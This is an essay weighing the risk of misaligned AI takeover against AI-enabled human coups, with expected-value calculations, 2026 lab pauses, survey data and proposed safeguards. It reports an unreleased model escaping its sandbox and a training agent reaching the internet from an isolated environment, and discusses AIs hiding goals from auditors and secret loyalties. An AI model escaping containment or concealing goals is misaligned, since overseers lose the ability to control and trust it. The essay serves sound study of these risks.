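In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Two of those companies did so within months.

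OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in late September, after an AI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. When training resumed, the company blocked internet access altogether. Its own AI agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that gave its models limited access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

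On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time these measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model, so its estimates aren't independent of the group's.

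| Measure | Lifland's median estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying one training run by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later | |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research 2 weeks later | Superintelligence 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60–90 days for Lifland) | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later | Superintelligence 126 days later |

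Delaying one training run gains little time because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even several times the estimated gain would be far short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year.

The value of a pause also depends on what the developer does with it. OpenAI used its September pause to close off routes by which its models could escape, which may have mattered more than the days it lost. Anthropic said it would use its delay partly to improve security, and stronger protection against theft would also help preserve the American lead. But Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check that the delay happened, because only Anthropic's own documents give the original date. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about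 a delay of more than a month.

So companies will slow down alone when they lose little by doing so. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying the stock. A longer pause would be a harder test, since American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that since 2025, OpenAI's rules have let it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

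A company that tries to lead by example may also speed up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices to attract the same employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic also induces rivals to race to superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

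The companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but competition law makes that difficult. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had already called some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. The law is meant to stop companies from acting as one, so it also protects against concentrated power. A merger would make it easier to slow down but would remove that protection.

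The government could control the pace of AI development itself. Amodei's November proposals would let it block the training or use of models that present an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving it this power despite "many huge problems", because the alternative is to trust the companies to judge their own risks. If the procedure failed, a law meant to prevent an AI takeover would make a coup easier, because a president could stop every company except a favoured one.

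## Deciding what to work on

A law that lets a president halt dangerous AI training could make an AI takeover less likely and a coup easier. Anyone deciding whether to support it has to weigh the two risks, as does anyone choosing between a career in alignment and one in preventing coups. Knowing which kind of takeover would be worse helps less with these choices than people might expect.

### What a percentage point is worth

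The value of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of the change in each outcome's probability times the value of that outcome:

Δ*V* = Σ Δ*pᵢ* × *vᵢ*.

The changes in probability add up to zero, because any probability one outcome loses goes to the others. On the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, suppose an AI takeover is worth 2 points, a human takeover 5 and shared control 20. These values are invented.

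If shared control is worth 20, human takeover 5 and AI takeover 2, then moving one percentage point of probability from AI takeover to shared control raises expected value by 0.01 × (20 − 2), or 0.18. But an AI that doesn't take over may obey a person who uses it to take over. If 30% of that probability goes to human takeover instead, the gain is 0.01 × (0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 20 − 2), or 0.135. Moving one percentage point from human takeover to shared control gains 0.01 × (20 − 5), or 0.15. In this case, a one-point cut in the chance of human takeover does slightly more good than the same cut for AI takeover, even though AI takeover is the worse outcome.

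The last column of the table swaps the two values, so that human takeover becomes the worse outcome.

| One percentage point moves | AI takeover worth 2, human takeover 5 | AI takeover worth 5, human takeover 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From AI takeover to shared control | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| From AI takeover, 30% to human takeover and 70% to shared control | 0.135 | 0.096 |
| From AI takeover to human takeover | 0.03 | −0.03 |
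| From human takeover to shared control | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| From human takeover, 30% to AI takeover and 70% to shared control | 0.096 | 0.135 |
| From human takeover to AI takeover | −0.03 | 0.03 |

With the original values, lowering the probability of AI takeover by one point gains between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on which outcomes become more likely instead. Swapping the values of AI takeover and human takeover changes the gain by less than this in most rows. If preventing human takeover always leads to shared control, preventing AI takeover is worth more only when less than 20% of the probability removed from it shifts to human takeover.

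If an action makes one kind of takeover less likely but nearly all of that probability moves to the other, whether it helps or harms depends on which takeover is worse. This might happen if researchers made AI obedient inside a company whose chief executive was almost certain to use it for a coup. With the swapped values, their work would do harm if more than five sixths of the probability it removed from AI takeover went to human takeover.

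The order also matters more to someone who thinks shared control is hardly better than a dictatorship. If shared control were worth 6 points instead of 20, and the takeovers kept their original values, cutting the probability of AI takeover by one percentage point would gain 0.037 points, even if 30% of that probability shifted to human takeover. Cutting the probability of human takeover by the same amount would gain only 0.01 points.

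These figures don't include how much it costs to reduce each risk by a percentage point. In the model used in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, policymakers divide a fixed budget among several risks, and each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by less than the one before. They do the most good when the last dollar spent on each risk they fund does the same amount of good. A government would therefore usually spend something on preventing both kinds of takeover, even if it was sure which was worse.

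### Whether one takeover would prevent the other

The hardest thing to estimate is how much preventing one kind of takeover would change the probability of the other, and people disagree even about whether it would raise or lower it. One forum participant objected to the claim that so few people work on AI-enabled coups that the work would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. The participant said a coup might prevent an AI takeover if it ended the race to build AI.

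Suppose a human takeover loses 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover loses all of it. If making a human takeover more likely reduces the chance of every other outcome by the same proportion, it raises the expected value of the future whenever the chance of AI takeover is above 10%. Many people who worry about AI think the chance is higher than that.

One reply was that a successful coup mostly replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over. The plotter has to trust the AI, because most humans oppose the plan and the plotter can't ask them to oversee the AI. If the AI seizes power and hands it to the plotter, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. If only 5% of the replaced futures would have ended in AI takeover, a coup loses 10% of the future's value and saves 5%.

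Someone else doubted that the handover would reveal much about alignment, since a misaligned AI might keep a human ruler in place as long as that was useful. A separate reply to the objector gave other reasons to think that preventing coups also makes AI takeover less likely. It argued that someone plotting a coup would rush AI systems into the army, follow AI-written plans that nobody else had checked, and train the systems to hide their loyalties from auditors. The prospect of absolute power would also give everyone more reason to race. Misaligned AIs could offer ambitious people power in return for help, much as the conquistadors are said to have played local rivals off against one another.

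This case seems stronger while several companies or countries are still racing, because one coup would not stop the rest from racing. If a single country is far ahead, a coup there might end the race. Both sides agreed that the answer depends on the measure. An audit could catch both a plotter and a misaligned AI, but a measure that stopped coups by making AI less obedient could increase the risk of AI takeover.

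### Worlds where the work makes a difference

Average futures may be the wrong ones to compare when estimating the values in the calculation. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that extra alignment work changes the result only where people would otherwise just barely fail.

For example, suppose an AI takeover is worth 0 points if alignment was hopeless and 6 if alignment barely failed, because the AI then keeps some human values. If alignment was hopeless in two thirds of takeovers and barely failed in the rest, the average takeover is worth 2 points.

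Futures under human control might also vary, averaging 15 points but worth only 10 where alignment barely succeeded, since developers who came that close to failure were probably rushing and may have neglected safeguards against coups too. Preventing an AI takeover would then gain 4 points in the worlds where extra research makes the difference, rather than the 13 suggested by comparing averages.

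Barely failing to align an AI could also be worse than failing completely. An AI with slightly distorted human values might fill the galaxy with conscious minds and mistreat them, while one with no such values might create none. If a near miss were worth −10 points and a success were worth 10, turning the near miss into a success would gain 20.

Alignment research can also improve futures in which AIs take over anyway. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that an AI with some concern for people might take power without violence and leave humanity a flourishing, self-governing society on Earth while it controlled everything outside the solar system. Teaching an AI good values would then help even if nobody managed to make it accept correction. The same values could also help if humans stayed in control, because the AI might push back when a user asked for selfish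 advice.

Trammell (2018) argues in *Which World Gets Saved* that preventing a catastrophe may save worlds that differ from the average one. If humans are permanently violent, they are more likely to start a war that ends civilisation, and a future full of such people might be bad. Preventing that war would therefore disproportionately save violent worlds, whereas deflecting an asteroid would save an average one, because asteroids are equally likely to hit peaceful and violent worlds.

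A country that stops a coup at the last moment probably still has weak courts, careless AI companies or an army that obeys the wrong people, so somebody may try again. If a later attempt has a 50% chance of succeeding, lowering the chance of human takeover by one percentage point gains 0.075 instead of 0.15. Strengthening the courts would do more lasting good because it would also protect against the next attempt.

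It's hard to know how far to take this reasoning. One reader of *Which World Gets Saved* thought the long-run value of the future depends mostly on broad facts, such as what minds tend to want, so it matters little which catastrophe people prevent. Others pointed out that many catastrophes would be accidents and would reveal little about human nature. A reader who often used this kind of argument to set priorities wasn't sure it had ever produced a useful conclusion, but did suggest one practical use. If alignment research matters most when the problem is neither trivial nor hopeless, it is worth more alongside efforts to make AI companies cautious, because somebody could still build a misaligned AI out of carelessness.

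### Where people are working now

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, has ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. At first it mainly meant misaligned AI, but it broadened its coverage in June 2025, as its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts loss of control of advanced AI first, AI-enabled concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third, and calls them nearly tied.

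Far more people work on preventing AI takeover than on stopping people from using AI to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people research AI alignment and control, while tens focus directly on power concentration. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a LessWrong post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, estimates that perhaps a dozen people work on power concentration full-time.

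If each doubling of the people working on a problem removed the same number of percentage points of risk, one more person would remove 20 times as much risk in a field of 50 as in a field of 1,000. To justify joining the larger field, preventing a percentage point of AI takeover risk would then have to be worth 20 times as much as preventing a point of human takeover risk. None of the values in the first table comes close to that. But nobody has shown that progress follows this pattern. A field may also be small because people don't know what to do in it, and the EuroSafeAI member gives that as one reason for writing the post.

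Funding for work on power concentration has begun to increase. As of September 2025, Hadshar knew of only one public round of grants for the problem, worth $4 million. In 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications in twelve areas, including secret loyalties, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Longview expected most grants to start at $100,000 to $2 million a year, and also offered to pay people to move into the field.

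Many leaders in AI safety want this shift. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, surveyed those who planned to attend. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median respondent estimated a 25% chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100.

Survey respondents said whether people working on existential risks should devote more or fewer resources to each area, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, had the highest average, at +0.78. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14, a slight preference for less. Respondents who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment,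 while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

These leaders were asked how current spending should change, and misalignment already gets most of the attention, so the −0.14 doesn't mean that they consider AI takeover less bad or less likely. One commenter on the published results guessed that some respondents had assumed a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another, while others had rated nearly everything as deserving more. One respondent reported rating areas mainly by how neglected they were.

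The sample is also narrow. The same commenter said the organisers had invited people with a particular outlook, which the commenter guessed represents about 30% of thinking on AI safety, and that attendees had received widely read memos in favour of work on human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees had voted those memos to the top, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them. There was broad agreement in the memos that lock-in by an authoritarian government with obedient AI could matter as much as misalignment. The survey and memos are good evidence that this group's priorities have changed, but weaker evidence that the new priorities are right.

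Someone choosing a career also has to consider what they would be good at. 80,000 Hours would rather have someone take an amazing opportunity on a second-tier problem than a mediocre one on a top problem. The survey respondents most often wanted much more money for advocacy, policy and similar work with institutions. Only 15% chose technical safety research as one of their three priorities, which put it tenth out of 14 options.

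### Measures that help against both takeovers

A measure that moves half a point from each takeover to shared control gains 0.165 points under either set of values in the first table. People who disagree about which takeover is worse can therefore support it for the same reason. Audits for hidden goals may be the best example. An auditor looks for signs that an AI is pursuing a goal its developers didn't disclose, whether it acquired the goal by accident in training or an executive put it there.

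Researchers have trained AIs with hidden objectives as a test, and Hadshar describes those objectives as basic and easy to detect. A secret loyalty might also leave traces in the training data. But the loyalty could be much harder to find if the company refused to give auditors enough access, or if its AI was far more capable than any the auditors had.

Better records would help the auditors. Longview Philanthropy suggests keeping logs of the training data and the training process, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in an independent registry. If somebody secretly altered the model, its fingerprint would no longer match the one in the registry. A fingerprint can't show that the original model was honest, so the registry is useful only together with an audit. Longview also warns that a government could use such systems to control how companies train AI.

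Protecting a model's files also reduces both risks. Security makes it harder for thieves to steal the model, for insiders to add a secret loyalty, and for a misaligned AI to tamper with its successor. Strong security slows the spread of AI, which leaves more power with the companies that already have it, but Hadshar expects security to reduce the concentration of power overall.

Developers could also train AI to follow the law instead of simply obeying its operator. Such an AI would refuse to help with an illegal coup and, if the training worked, would not seize power itself. Anthropic already asks for something similar. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to.

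A written rule is not enough by itself, because training the model to follow it may not work. A plotter who controls the training could also remove the rule, so this measure depends on audits and security. Longview Philanthropy wants companies to publish the rules for models they build for governments, armies and their own internal use, which are the models a plotter would most want.

Even an honest developer would struggle to decide what the rules should say. An official might give an order that looks valid but that the AI expects a court to strike down. If the AI refuses, it is acting on its own prediction of the ruling. A legal order could also help somebody take power, for instance after a legislature had voted to give up its authority. An AI that follows only the law would carry out that order, while one that judges legitimacy for itself might refuse orders from an elected government.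 One partial answer is to require several people to approve the most consequential actions, as the EuroSafeAI member proposes, so that no single official or AI has the final say.

Openness about what AI can do and who is using it would help legislators, journalists and rival companies notice trouble early. One participant in the forum exchange about coups thought openness reduced both takeover risks, but admitted that someone who fully trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that openness would hinder that company. The participant thought no company deserved that much trust.

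In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each allowed outside evaluators to work inside the company. Such evaluators could examine models the public never sees and watch how staff use them, so they might notice either a misaligned AI or an executive with suspicious privileges. They offer little protection against an executive who can dismiss them or keep their findings secret. To protect against a president, they would need a way to report to Congress or the courts as well as to the White House.

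Time limits on new laws and institutions could make several kinds of lock-in less likely. Forethought recommends requiring governments to renew major new rules, especially those about rights for AIs or ownership of space, after a period such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. The countries that created Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements, which helped persuade hesitant governments to join, and negotiated permanent ones later. Since AI could fit a century of change into a few years, a law might expire after computers had done a certain amount of work rather than after a set number of years. A time limit works only while somebody can enforce it, so it would restrain a government that answers to courts far more than one with an AI army.

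### Measures that trade one risk for another

Merging AI projects could slow a race but would give anyone plotting to seize power a single target. With the original values, a merger that moved two percentage points from AI takeover to shared control and one point from shared control to human takeover would gain 0.21 points. If it moved three points to human takeover instead of one, it would lose 0.09 points. Swapping the values of AI and human takeover changes the size of these results but not whether the merger helps. Estimating how much a merger changes each risk is more useful than arguing about which takeover is worse.

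Some measures make it harder for one person to seize power but easier for another. Hadshar gives the example of closer government oversight of AI companies, which makes it harder for an executive to take over but may make it easier for an official. If oversight prevented one point of company takeover but added 0.8 points of government takeover, the net gain would be only 0.03. Oversight by several branches of government would keep more of the benefit.

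Spreading computing power among democracies involves a similar trade-off. Forethought suggests that American allies build more data centres and produce more of the world's advanced chips. This would give them bargaining power if the United States pulled far ahead, and a coup in Washington would not give the plotters control of all the best AI. But more countries with powerful AI could mean more competitors in a race. Allies could limit this risk by agreeing on shared safety rules before they build the data centres.

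### Banning superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence could prevent all four outcomes in which someone or something gains a decisive lead. One reader of Hadshar's profile on extreme power concentration said the best available answer was to ban superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, though only as a stopgap, and regretted that the profile's list of solutions left this out. One survey respondent also wanted a separate category for a slowdown or moratorium, rated "much more". This respondent agreed that it would be very hard to achieve, but thought every plan for going ahead at full speed looked fragile.

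If the chance of AI takeover is 20% and the chance of human takeover is 10%, a ban that moved all of that probability to shared control would gain 5.1 points under the original values. Raising the chance of such a ban by one percentage point would gain 0.051 points. Campaigners would have to raise it by about 2.6 percentage points to do as much good as someone who cut the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point, with 30% of that reduction passing to human takeover. That might be realistic if public opinion were about to change, but hardly if the US and Chinese governments were both determined to continue.

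The calculation assumes that the ban is complete and lasts. One participant replied to the reader that AI that could do most human work might let people concentrate power dangerously even without superintelligence, so governments would have to ban that too, perhaps quite soon. The reader didn't think this changed much, because AI at that level could quickly build superintelligence. Another participant suggested allowing capable AI but restricting it to uses like teaching, where it would not take away people's bargaining power. That would be hard to enforce, since the same AI could do many other jobs.

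Enforcement might concentrate power. Inspectors could watch huge data centres if only those could produce superintelligence, but they would have to watch almost everyone if ordinary computers eventually became enough. A commenter on Davidson's post, thinking about dangerous technologies in general, could find no adequate government response that didn't resemble a totalitarian surveillance state. The commenter hoped that people could let one another's AIs scan their computers and report only serious threats, but nobody has tried this on anything near the necessary scale.

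The condition for lifting the ban also matters. If governments lifted it as soon as researchers could make AI reliably obedient, they would be lifting it just when a coup became most practical. To protect against human takeover as well, governments would first have to settle who could command the AI and who could stop those people.

### How work on power concentration can backfire

Unlike publicity about a dangerous chemical, research about how to seize power could increase the danger it describes, because people who want power can read it. Hadshar warns that detailed accounts of AI-enabled coups could give them ideas. Warnings could also lead people who would have been content to share power to try to seize it because they think somebody else is about to. Those who stand to gain from concentrated power might organise against safeguards they would otherwise have ignored.

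A method for auditing AI or a rule about openness is of little use to someone plotting a coup, but a step-by-step account of how a coup might succeed could be very useful. Researchers need some such accounts to know what to defend against, but they can share the most sensitive details only with people who build the defences. Hadshar prefers the term "power concentration" to "power grabs" because it sounds less like an accusation. Officials who would have to cooperate on safeguards may be more willing to discuss the problem under that name.

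Party politics could do as much damage as people plotting a coup. If voters came to see protection against AI-enabled coups as an attack on one party, the other party might support it only while out of office. Longview Philanthropy refuses to fund partisan proposals or attempts to influence elections. It also asks applicants how others could misuse their work and whether the work might worsen other extreme risks, including AI systems that seek power.
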